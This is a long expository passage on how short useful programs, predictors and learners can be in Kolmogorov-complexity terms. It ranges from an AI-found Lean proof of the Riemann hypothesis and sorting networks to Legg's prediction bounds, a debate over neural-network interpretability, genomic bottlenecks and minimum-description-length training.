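On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consisted of 175,187 files in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a rewritten version in two editions. Both editions prove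 the same five theorems as the original, and the compact one passed all of Rubinstein's checks, which used Lean's own proof checker and five independent ones.

Published line counts differ because some include comments and blank lines. The figures below combine those in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) and *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a Chinese news report.

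| Version | Date | All lines | Code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 November | 17,507,967 | – |
| Original, trimmed by volunteers | 26 November | 13,737,791 | – |
| Rewritten, readable edition | 25 November | 477,927 | about 300,000 |
| Rewritten, compact edition | 25 November | about 113,000 | about 76,000 |

Counting all lines, the compact edition is about 155 times shorter than the original. Automatic tools had shortened it far less. According to Jay, one project that deleted every part the final theorems didn't use could remove only about 8%, and the result never compiled. Nearly all of the original was in use, so making it much shorter required different proofs of the same results.

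The compact edition therefore does the same job as the original, much as two different weight files can compute the same function, but it isn't a compressed copy, since nobody could reconstruct the 17 million lines from it. The line count isn't an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, because a program could go through all possible texts in order until Lean accepts one as a proof of the five theorems, and print it. That program needs only Lean, the library of definitions and the five statements, however long the proof turns out to be, but it would never finish in practice. In November, the shortest known proof that a computer can check in a reasonable time got shorter. Jay reports that compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful server, while an ordinary 12-core machine can build the new version in one or two hours.

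Nobody knows how much further the length can fall. By 27 November volunteers had merged more than 2,000 further changes into the readable edition, but it still had about 480,000 lines. Dehaye, a mathematician who was working on a shorter version himself, thinks the effort is stuck in a "local minimum", where small changes no longer help and only a new idea would.

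## Are useful programs among the compressible exceptions?

Searching through all texts until Lean accepts one also works for programs, as long as a short test can recognise the right one. If a computer can decide whether a candidate passes, then the test plus the instruction "try all candidates in order and print the first that passes" describes that program, and this description is only slightly longer than the test. Many useful programs have specifications much shorter than their code, which is a reason to expect them among the rare compressible strings.

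### A short test gives a short description

A sorting network puts a fixed number of values in order by a fixed sequence of comparators. Each comparator looks at two positions and swaps their values if they are in the wrong order. For three inputs, it is enough to compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. A network that correctly sorts every input made up of zeros and ones also sorts everything else, so a computer can check a network on n inputs with 2^n trials. The following program therefore prints a smallest sorting network for n inputs:

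1. Go through all sequences of comparators, shortest first.
2. Run each one on all 2^n inputs of zeros and ones.
3. Print the first sequence that sorts them all, and stop.

A Python program that prints such a network takes under 300 characters, or 2,400 bits, and only the number n changes from one network to the next. Each network's complexity is therefore at most K(n) plus a constant.

For nine inputs, the search program saves no space. The smallest network has 25 comparators, each of which is one of 36 possible pairs, so writing it out takes only about 130 bits. A network for 1,000 inputs has to respond differently to each of the 1,000! possible orders of its inputs, so it needs at least log₂(1,000!), or 8,530, comparators. Listing them at 19 bits each takes more than 160,000 bits, while the search program is still under 2,400 bits.

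The program takes far too long to run. Even for nine inputs, it has to reject about 2 × 10^37 sequences of 24 comparators before it tries any with 25. Robert Floyd found a network with 25 in 1964, but nobody knew that it was the smallest until 2014, when Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues ruled out 24 by exploiting symmetries and using a logic solver (*Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)*). *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) proved that the minimum is 35 comparators for 11 inputs and 39 for 12. For 13 inputs, the minimum was known only to lie between 43 and 45 as of August 2026, according to *Optimal sorting networks*, an entry in an online list of open problems. The short Python program completely describes a smallest network for 13 inputs, but nobody knows how many comparators that network has.

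Testing a single candidate can also be slow. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a report on an AI research agent, checking a 31-input network on all 2^31 inputs took 8 to 15 seconds. Each additional input doubles the number of trials, so the same method would take more than 100 trillion years for 100 inputs. Probably no fast method works for every network, because the problem is co-NP-complete (*An Improved Subsumption Testing Algorithm for the Optimal-Size Sorting Network Problem*, 2017).

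An object with a short specification is not necessarily useful or easy to compute. By Shannon's counting argument, some truth tables with 20 inputs need circuits with more than 17,476 gates. A short program could find and print the alphabetically first of these tables, so that table has low Kolmogorov complexity even though every circuit for it is large.

For everyday software, the test also has to cover all the behavior that matters. If it checks only a thousand inputs, the first program to pass may contain a table of a thousand answers and fail on everything else. If it specifies the output for every input, the search gives an upper bound on the function complexity K(f), but not on the complexity of the code a developer wrote. When input size is limited, any program can also serve as a test, which a candidate passes if it gives the same output on every input. The shortest exact test and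 the shortest program therefore have the same length, to within a constant. So a useful program is compressible if and only if an exact specification of what it does is short.

### Random programs and simple outputs

Another argument starts from random programs. Suppose a universal machine reads coin flips until they form a complete program, and then runs it. Any particular program of m bits comes up with probability 2^(−m). The probability P(x) that the machine prints x is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that print x. The shortest of them alone contributes 2^(−K(x)). *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) credits the idea to Solomonoff and the main result, the coding theorem, to Leonid Levin, who proved in 1974 that P(x) is never much larger than that contribution:

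2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c).

The right-hand side is surprising, since a string might be likely only because a huge number of long programs print it. The proof shows that even such a string has a short description. It uses a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total, for each string, of the probabilities of the programs that have printed it so far. Whenever the total for x first exceeds 2^(−m), the procedure reserves a new code word of m + 1 bits for x. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so by Kraft's inequality there are always enough code words. The shortest code word for x is at most two bits longer than −log₂ P(x), and together with the fixed procedure it describes x.

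A million-bit string with a 200-bit program therefore has a probability of at least 2^(−200), while a particular patternless string of that length has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). But most outputs need not be simple. If a program of about 200 bits makes the machine copy the next million flips, all the patternless strings together also have a probability of about 2^(−200). In general, the string of n zeros is as likely as all the patternless n-bit strings together, to within a constant factor.

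Ordinary computable processes often show a weaker pattern called simplicity bias, in which complex outputs are rare and the most frequent outputs are simple. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) notes that many simple outputs are also rare, with probabilities far below those the coding theorem would give them. For example, if a process copies n random bits, a string of n zeros is as unlikely as any other string.

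*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) uses a two-part description to explain such cases. We can describe an input by giving its output x and an index into the list of inputs that produce x. If x is simple and the list is short, every input on it is also simple, and simple inputs are rare.

The coding theorem shows that a bias toward simple outputs can arise without anyone intending it, even though complex strings far outnumber simple ones. It doesn't show that useful programs are simple, because it describes the outputs of a machine fed random bits, and people don't write software at random.

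### Structured problems and simple solvers

Machine learning offers more direct evidence, because learning from examples fails unless the problem has some structure. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, study a learner that sees the correct yes-or-no labels for some inputs and must guess the rest. Their version of the "no free lunch" theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely. The labels the learner has seen then carry no information about the others, so every learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong on average.

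That average gives almost all its weight to labellings with no pattern. Lattimore and Hutter instead weight each labelling by how likely a random program is to produce it, which favours simple labellings. They prove that a learner can then do only slightly better than chance, a result they call "extremely weak". The learner in the proof does little more than guess yes when every label so far has been yes.

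Their stronger result concerns a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with the examples. If there are n inputs and the learner sees a small, randomly chosen fraction θ of the labels, its error rate on the rest is at most about

2K(f) / (nθ),

where K(f) is the complexity of the full labelling given the inputs. With a million inputs, a tenth of the labels and a rule of 1,000 bits, the learner is wrong on about 2% of the unseen inputs at most. With a rule of 100,000 bits, the formula gives 200%, which is no guarantee at all.

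The random choice of examples matters. Suppose the inputs are the 16 four-bit strings and the label is the first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings, which all begin with 0, will probably settle on "always 0" and mislabel the other eight.

This learner cannot be built, because finding the simplest consistent labelling requires computing something like K(x), which is uncomputable. The theorem also does not show whether the problems people care about are simple. Lattimore and Hutter argue only that patternless problems are no more interesting than predicting coin flips.

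Suppose a real learning program is given 10,000 labels, at inputs picked by a fixed rule, and then labels the rest of a million inputs without a mistake. The program and the 10,000 labels together describe the whole labelling, so it must be compressible. If the program is wrong on 5% of the remaining inputs, an exact description also needs a list of corrections of up to about 280,000 bits. Successful learning therefore shows that a problem has a short approximate description, but the exact description may still be long.

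### Facts that no rule produces

Some useful programs consist mostly of such details. One example is a phone book program that returns a subscriber's number when someone types in a name. Suppose there are a million subscribers, all with different names, and the phone company gave each a different seven-digit number at random.

The code for looking up a name takes a few thousand bits. The list of names can also be compressed. Its million entries are in alphabetical order, so we don't have to record which of the 1,000,000! possible orders they are in, which saves about 18.5 million bits. Giving common surnames short codes can shorten the list further.

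The numbers alone take up 56 million bits as ordinary text. Storing each as a whole number below ten million cuts this to about 23.2 million bits. The counting argument shows that almost no random assignment of numbers to names has a description much shorter than that, even when the names are already known. Allowing 1% of the answers to be wrong saves only about 1% of the bits.

A real phone book would have more structure. If the first three digits depend only on the subscriber's district, and the book lists everyone's district, we need to store only four digits per person, or about 13 million bits. The table of districts and their codes adds perhaps 10,000 bits to the rule and removes about 10 million bits from the content. No such rule exists for the last four digits if the company assigned them at random.

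The short-test argument doesn't apply to a phone book, because a test that accepts only the right one has to contain all the numbers. Dictionaries and maps can be partly compressed. The plural "cats" follows from "cat" by a rule, but nothing about the animal determines the word "cat". Hills help predict where rivers run, but a map still has to record where the hills are. The facts in programs like these set a minimum length that better code can't reduce.

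### How much code can programs share?

Most software mixes rules with lists of facts, and much of it repeats what other programs already do. In *Software Libraries and Their Reuse*, Veldhuizen (2005) works out how much new code programmers can avoid writing by calling shared libraries. He treats the programs people want to write in a given field as random draws from a probability distribution. Each field has an entropy parameter H between 0 and 1, which is the average number of bits the best possible encoding needs to identify one program, divided by the program's length when written without a library. H is 1 if all programs are equally likely and close to 0 if everyone wants nearly the same thing.

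Shannon proved that no code can do better than this average. A program that calls library routines is a coded version of the full program, so on average it can't be shorter than H times the original length. Libraries can therefore supply at most a fraction 1 − H of the code. In a field with H = 0.3, a million-bit program will on average need at least 300,000 bits of new code, however good the library. Veldhuizen quotes a recommendation to take up to 85% of code from libraries, which is possible only if H is 0.15 or less.

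H measures how much programs have in common, while K(x) measures how short a single program can be by itself. The two can differ greatly, because the library's length doesn't count towards programs that use it. But by the invariance theorem, a library can save a program at most as many bits as the library contains, plus a constant. As programs get longer, the bits saved by a fixed library therefore become a negligible share of their length. Veldhuizen concludes that no finite library can reach the limit H in a field where programs have no substantially shorter equivalents.

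Veldhuizen calls such fields "honest", but he assumes honesty without measuring it. The assumption is strong when H is below 1. If a fixed computable rule gave the probability of each program, a code built from that rule would shorten the average program to about H times its length, so programs would have shorter equivalents. His fields can therefore exist only if no such rule describes what people want from software.

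He also argues that compiled C programs are almost surely incompressible, even if we allow any shorter program with the same behaviour. A C program can contain an arbitrary block of data and print it, so there are nearly as many behaviours as programs of a given size. But if the printing code takes 100 bytes, this argument guarantees only that about one program in 2^800 is incompressible in this sense. The rest could all behave simply, as programs that begin with "stop" do.

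Veldhuizen's data come from three Unix systems. On the Linux machine he counted references to 455,716 components, mostly library routines, in 12,136 program files. The number of references to a component was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the thousandth most popular was used about a tenth as often as the hundredth. The number of distinct components grew as about the 0.8 power of the amount of code examined, so doubling the code raised it by about 74%. Programs on these machines shared many components, but they also kept calling routines that had not appeared before. The counts don't give a value for H, so we can't tell from them how much of the code was truly new.

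### Small networks on the ARC puzzles

Small neural networks give a more recent test of how short a useful program can be. Each puzzle in François Chollet's ARC-AGI-1 benchmark (2019) shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule changes them, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. People designed the rules for other people to discover, so each probably has a short description.

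In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) present CompressARC, a system built to exploit this. It has 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Liao and Gu imagine the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, with anything allowed in place of the missing answer. That program would probably print the correct answer, because one that broke the puzzle's rule would take extra bits to describe. Searching through all programs would take too long, so CompressARC adjusts a network to print the known grids using as little additional information as possible.

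In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to their position in the grid. After training, four of the network's 18 input tables held nearly all the information specific to the puzzle. These four contained the positions of the lines between boxes and a list matching colours to directions, much as a person might state the rule.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles, at about 20 minutes each. A standard image network trained under the same restriction solved 0.75%. But CompressARC's 76,000 weights take 1.2 million bits at 16 bits each, which is too long to be a short description of a puzzle, since eight full-sized grids take about 24,000. The quantity that CompressARC minimises does not include the weights. Liao and Gu also designed the network by hand to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured puzzles alike, so the code contains much of the network's information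 about the puzzles.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters in two layers and applies those layers repeatedly to improve its answer. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) gives the figures for a simplified version with a network of the same size. The table compares these systems with larger ones. The scores allow two attempts per puzzle and don't all come from the same set of puzzles.

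| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million, plus embeddings | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Simplified version | 7 million, plus embeddings | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Grok 4 (thinking) | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| OpenAI o3 (high) | unpublished | 87.5% | – |

The embeddings matter for any claim about compactness. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives each puzzle its own embedding of 512 learned numbers, and does the same for each of about 1,000 rotated, recoloured or shifted versions of the puzzle. With 960 puzzles, the embeddings could contain nearly half a billion numbers, about 70 times as many as the network itself.

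Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested what these lists do in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*. A published copy of the model solved 40% of the puzzles with the right lists and none with a blank or random one. The researchers suggest that each list works like a small program for one puzzle and the network like an interpreter. The 40% score also depends on a vote over 1,000 versions of each puzzle. With a single version, the model scored 29.25%, and for the puzzles it solved that way, the network and one list are enough. A list takes 8,192 bits at 16 bits per number, so the solver for each of these puzzles has a conditional complexity of at most about 8,000 bits given the network.

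DeepSeek R1 has nearly 100,000 times as many parameters as the Tiny Recursive Model and scored far lower, but it can also write essays and translate. A program with a narrow skill can therefore be much smaller than a general-purpose one, as we would expect from the short-test argument.

The essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that AI has passed the human score on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the benchmark, because the proper human score is about 53%, not the 100% on the official leaderboard. The current version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 100% on the public demonstration games in July 2026. Another entry from that month scored 99% with a coding agent that writes a Python program to simulate each game, checks the program and uses it to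 plan moves. This score suggests that a Python program can capture the rules of nearly all these games, even if finding it takes a much larger program.

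## Must a program that predicts well be long?

A short Python program can predict what happens next in one ARC game, but a system that has to handle any game may need a much longer program. In an extreme version of this task, a program must be able to learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to n. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that such a program must itself have a complexity of about n.

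### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Legg defines a predictor as a program that reads any finite string of bits and guesses the next bit. It may use as much time and memory as it needs, but it must always produce a guess. It learns an infinite sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Legg considers only sequences that some program can print, and the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest such program.

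For any predictor p, the following procedure prints a sequence on which every one of p's guesses is wrong:

1. Run p on the bits printed so far.
2. Print the opposite of its guess.
3. Go back to step 1.

Here are the results for three simple predictors, which guess 0 when there is no earlier bit to copy.

| Predictor | Sequence that defeats it |
|---|---|
| Copy the last bit | 10101010… |
| Copy the bit two places back | 11001100… |
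| Copy the bit four places back | 1111000011110000… |

The second predictor learns the sequence that the first can't learn, and the third learns the sequences that the first and second can't, but each predictor still can't learn the sequence that is always the opposite of what it predicts.

The procedure consists of p and a loop of some fixed length c, so the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the function complexity of p. If K(p) + c were n or less, p would fail on a sequence of complexity at most n. A predictor that learns all such sequences must therefore satisfy

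K(p) > n − c.

If the loop takes 1,000 bits, no predictor shorter than 999,000 bits can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million.

The argument also applies to predictors that give probabilities, because the procedure can print whichever bit p assigns the lower probability. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a construction of this kind in 1963 to criticise Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction, as Sterkenburg (2026) recounts in *Solomonoff Induction*. Putnam showed that no computable method can learn every computable sequence, and Legg added the link to program length.

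### A long predictor and a slow one

Some predictors nearly match this limit. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To guess the next bit, Legg's predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed a bit at that position. It then copies that bit from a program whose earlier output matches the sequence so far. Programs that stall or stop eventually drop out, leaving only the h that print forever. After enough bits, all of those that still match the sequence print the same continuation, so every later guess is correct.

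Apart from a fixed amount of code, this predictor contains only the number h, which takes n + 1 bits, and about 2 log₂ n bits to mark where h ends. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits. None of these bits describes a pattern in any particular sequence. The predictor needs h to determine when to stop waiting for the other programs. No general method can compute h, because that would require deciding which programs run forever.

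Without h, a much shorter predictor still learns a very large class of sequences. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and copies the first one that agrees with the data and has already printed the next bit. Legg proves that this one program learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can print within 2ⁿ steps, for all n beyond some point. Sequences that only long predictors can learn exist, but they take even longer to compute.

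The short predictor is far too slow to use. After 100 bits, it must run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or roughly 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. The sequence that does the opposite of each of its predictions takes about as long to compute, so the predictor can fail on that sequence without contradicting the result.

Legg points out that the original argument also works for measures of complexity that count running time, because reversing a guess takes almost no time. Suppose a predictor answers in slightly under a second and learns every sequence that a program of up to n bits can print at one symbol per second. The predictor must be at least about n bits long. If it were much shorter, a program of up to n bits could run it and print the opposite of each guess, producing one of these sequences, and the predictor would get every symbol wrong. A shorter predictor would have to be slower,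 so the theorem constrains universal prediction by programs that people can actually run.

Legg also extends Chaitin's limit on proofs to predictors. For any consistent formal system that can express claims of the form "program p learns every sequence of complexity up to n", there is a number m such that the system can't prove any such claim when n is above m. If it could, a short program could search the system's proofs and print such a predictor, as in Chaitin's argument. The predictor's complexity would then be only about log₂ n, but the first theorem requires about n. Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and machine.

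His conclusion that nobody can find these powerful predictors using mathematics is a little too strong. For n = 2,000, we can write down a predictor for each possible value of h, fewer than 2²⁰⁰¹ in all, and prove that at least one of them works, but we can't prove which one. The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs of weaker claims, such as that a predictor learns every repeating sequence.

### Solomonoff induction

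In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a universal predictor that has a short definition. Solomonoff induction starts with every computable method of assigning probabilities to the next bit, and gives each method a weight that halves with every extra bit in the length of its program. Its prediction is the weighted average of the methods' predictions. When the next bit arrives, it multiplies each method's weight by the probability that method gave to the bit, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

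We can measure how well this works by log loss, the number of bits needed to encode the true outcomes using the predicted probabilities. On any sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any method in the pool by at most the method's length in bits, because the mixture gives the whole sequence at least 2^(−length) times the probability that the method gives it. If a 1,000-bit program predicts an infinite sequence perfectly, the mixture's total log loss on that sequence is at most 1,000 bits. Each time the mixture gives the true next bit a probability below 1/2, it loses more than one bit, so this happens fewer than 1,000 times.

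This guarantee is much weaker without averaging. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) compares the mixture with a learner that always follows the single most probable hypothesis. If the true hypothesis takes L bits to describe, the bound on total error is proportional to L for the mixture and to 2ᴸ for the other learner, whose error is that large in some constructed cases.

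The mixture isn't computable. If it were, its opposite sequence would be computable too, and some method in the pool would predict that sequence perfectly. The mixture would then have to learn the sequence, but by construction it never does. Leonid Levin's version of the theory adds methods that may never finish an answer. With these included, one can list the whole pool and approximate the mixture's probabilities for whole strings from below. But according to Sterkenburg, when one approximates its predictions for the next bit, one can never know how close the current approximation is.

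Anyone using the method therefore has to decide when to stop computing. If a program makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which fails to predict some sequence barely more complex than the program. So Legg's theorem is compatible with Solomonoff's short definition, because universal prediction has a short description only if the predictor doesn't always have to produce a prediction.

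Researchers sometimes describe Solomonoff induction as an ideal for machine learning to approximate. Sterkenburg doubts that this ideal gives much guidance, because every computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine. He argues that a practical learner has to make narrower assumptions than Solomonoff's, and that it works well only if those assumptions suit its data.

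### Does better AI have to be harder to interpret?

In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether anyone could have built powerful AI that people can read. If programmers wrote facts such as "tires are usually black" into its source code, the code would become enormous, since there are many types of tyre, some aren't black, and even black ones change colour in mud. If they didn't, the code would have to define a learning algorithm that picks up such facts by itself. That algorithm could be simple and readable, but Byrnes notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already had such an algorithm.

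One commenter cited Legg's paper as proof that the problem was unavoidable. On this reading, a computable learner can predict complex sequences only if it is equally complex. Better AI, which has to predict more complex things, would therefore have to be more complex itself, and what it learned would be harder to interpret.

The first step contradicts a lemma in the same paper. A program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that begins with a million coin flips and continues with zeros forever, though the sequence has a complexity of about a million bits. A less trivial example is a million coin flips repeated endlessly. A short program that looks for repetition learns this sequence, and would do equally well if the repeated block were a billion bits long.

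Legg's lower bound applies to a predictor that must learn *all* sequences up to a given complexity, including one constructed to defeat it. An AI system only has to predict the world it is in. The opposite sequence for a language model would consist of the words to which it assigns the lowest probability, one after another, and hardly anyone would want to predict that text. The sequence may not even be hard to predict. A language model uses only a limited stretch of preceding text, so if the same stretch always leads to the same prediction, the opposite sequence must eventually repeat, and the short program that looks for repetition would learn it.

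The commenter does have a point about what a system must contain once it has learned. For a predictor p and a finite string x, let L(x) be p's total log loss on x. We can describe x by giving p and then the code for x based on p's probabilities, so

K(p) + L(x) ≥ K(x) − c.

A program that predicts x perfectly from the first bit has almost no log loss, so it must be about as long as the shortest description of x. A shorter program can predict well later on, but its log loss while it learns must make up the difference in length. In the example of the repeated coin flips, the short program loses about a million bits on the first pass and very little after that, because its memory then contains the million flips. If we freeze the program and its memory, they must include those million bits to continue the sequence without seeing the earlier part.

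A neural network's training program can likewise be as short as Karpathy's 200 lines, while the weights it produces fill gigabytes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar distinction when he compares building such systems to growing a plant, where developers set the conditions for growth but don't design the resulting structure.

How much of that structure is necessary depends on how many irreducible facts the data contains, and Legg's theorem doesn't give that number. Even if the number is large, interpretation need not be hard. The phone book program, for example, contains at least 23 million bits of patternless numbers but is easy to understand.

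### The human genome as a short learner

The brain is a natural test of how short a powerful learner can be. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possible letters, so it contains about 6 billion bits. That is about a twentieth the size of the weight file of a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight.

The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 10 billion neurons and, on a common estimate, around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. The genome has about one bit for every 16,000 synapses. Naming one neuron out of 10 billion takes 33 bits, so listing where every synapse leads would take more than 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, about half a million times the size of the genome. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the minimum at 10¹⁵ bits. Alexei Koulakov, who co-wrote the paper, gives a ratio of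 400,000 in ScienceBlog's *AI Scientists Unlock Nature’s Data Compression Secret*.

Some animals do have enough space in their genomes to list which neurons connect. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of their connections takes about 91,000 bits. Its genome is about 200 million bits, enough to hold that table about 2,000 times.

The human genome has to rely on rules for growing a brain. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), from the same laboratory, likewise stresses that brain development follows orderly rules and isn't a "look-up table". But rules can't add information, so if development were a fixed computation on 6 billion bits, the complexity of the finished wiring would also be at most about 6 billion bits, however many synapses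 it had. Any further complexity in an adult brain must come from the environment, including everything the person has learned, or from chance events during growth.

The genome, at most 6 billion bits, is therefore enough to specify a learner that can acquire language, mathematics and a profession. The learner's own description may be much shorter, since much of the genome concerns the rest of the body or has no known function. But a genome is a program for a very particular machine, a fertilised egg, whose own structure should count towards the description for the same reason that a software library does. We also can't use the comparison to work out how many bits a person learns, because some of the wiring that the genome leaves open may be random.

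Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much skill can pass through such a bottleneck. They trained a large network on a task and a much smaller "genomic" network to reproduce the large network's weights. The small network takes binary labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair gives all the large network's weights. The team repeatedly trained the large network on the task, fitted the small one to the resulting weights, and restarted the large network from the small one's output.

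The table shows how often the large networks classified new images correctly using only the weights that the small networks generated, without further training.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct when fully trained, without compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
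| Colour photos in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| Colour photos in ten categories | 1.4 million | 361 times | 56% | 89% |

In the video game BeamRider, performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. Shuffling the weights reduced accuracy on the digits to chance, so their arrangement mattered.

These results are evidence that working networks can have descriptions hundreds of times shorter than their weight lists, with some loss of accuracy. They are weaker evidence that a program that learns can be short, because the small network encodes a skill that the large one has already acquired. Compression gave the photo classifier a head start but didn't make it learn faster afterwards. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. The method also copies trained weights back into the "genome",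 which evolution can't do directly. The compression is also far below a factor of 400,000.

### Is the complexity in the network or in the world?

A short learning program can have long learned content, but that doesn't explain why the content is so hard to read. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, and others have blamed the "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers in neural networks and suggested looking for a more readable kind of system. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, disagrees. It argues that general intelligence probably requires large numbers of simple connected units, as in brains, and that matrices are the most readable version we know of. Biological neurons, by comparison, fire at irregular times, and even measuring the strength of one connection can be difficult.

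1a3orn's main claim in the essay is that a model trained to predict all human text has to represent an enormous range of things, because people can write about anything that exists or could exist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. 1a3orn predicts that any other kind of model that matched the perplexity of today's networks would be no simpler than GPT-4 and would also be hard to interpret at first.

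Several replies to *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* challenge this. According to one, it is extremely likely that some simpler model predicts text at least as well as GPT-4, because there are so many possible models. This seems right if "simpler" means having a shorter description, since ordinary training doesn't search for the shortest one. But neither side estimates how much shorter the description could be, and the subject matter still sets some minimum length.

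Another reply is that the content must be long but could be better organized. Suppose a huge team of programmers wrote a chatbot in Python, with a chess engine, an algebra package and a giant list of facts. Changing the entry "penguins live in Antarctica" to "penguins live in Canada" would change the program's poems about Canada and its guesses about the traditional Canadian diet. This program might be as long as a trained network, but people could find the parts they were looking for. An interpretability researcher likewise agreed that readable alternatives seem doomed, but argued that networks are hard to understand partly because they store what they learn in confusing ways, not only because of their subject matter.

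People also disagree about whether anyone could find a more readable program without training a network first. One critic argued that interpretability research already assumes such a program exists, so people could in principle have written it directly. 1a3orn replied that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. Many neural networks can be converted into decision trees (long lists of yes-or-no questions) that give exactly the same answers, but searching for the tree directly might take longer than the sun will last. Another participant pointed to chess, where programmers wrote by hand rules for judging positions that worked reasonably well for years before neural networks replaced them.

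## Does training favour networks with short descriptions?

When a network learns its own rules, the training method determines which of many possible weight files we get. Two files can behave identically even though one is far simpler, as the toy network with redundant units showed. A network that has memorised the training examples also fits them as well as one that has found the rule behind them, so any preference for short descriptions has to come from the training method, for example from a penalty on complicated weights.

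### Paying for the weights

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, turns simplicity into a quantity to minimise. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have a list of inputs, while only the sender knows the correct outputs. The sender transmits a network, followed by the corrections that the receiver needs to get every output right. The best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

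total length = bits for the network + bits for the corrections.

The message is a two-part description, with the network as the rule and corrections to its predictions as the second part. A network that only stores the outputs needs no corrections, but describing it takes as many bits as listing the outputs, so the message is no shorter.

In 1993, Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, applied the principle to training. The simplest code they considered assumes that weights follow a bell curve around zero, so weights near zero get the shortest code words. The number of bits for a weight w then grows in proportion to w². If errors follow a bell curve too, the total length is, apart from constants,

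(sum of squared errors) / 2σ² + (sum of squared weights) / 2τ²,

where σ and τ are the widths of the two curves. Minimising this sum amounts to weight decay, a method that was already in use and is still standard. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error.

Hinton and van Camp considered weight decay a crude version of the minimum description length principle. Weight decay specifies every weight with the same precision, even where a rough value would do. Their method adds random noise to each weight during training and adjusts the amount. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise adds few bits to the description length, because the sender can choose its exact value at random from a wide range. After getting all the correct outputs, the receiver can rerun the training, work out the range and recover the random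 choices. Those choices can carry a separate message, so their bits don't count towards the description length.

They tested the method on peptides, short chains of amino acids. The network had to predict how effective each molecule was from 128 measurements, and it had 521 weights but only 105 training examples. On 420 other molecules, the network's error without any penalty was 0.967, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average. Carefully tuned weight decay reduced the error to 0.317, and the new method reduced it to 0.286.

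But the network with the shortest total description they found was useless, because it always gave the average as its answer. With so few examples, good predictions saved fewer bits on corrections than this code needed to describe the weights. Hinton and van Camp called the result "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of describing weights. They avoided the useless network by starting with 5% of the penalty on the weights and raising it in steps, which led to a useful network with a longer total description.

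### Searching for short programs directly

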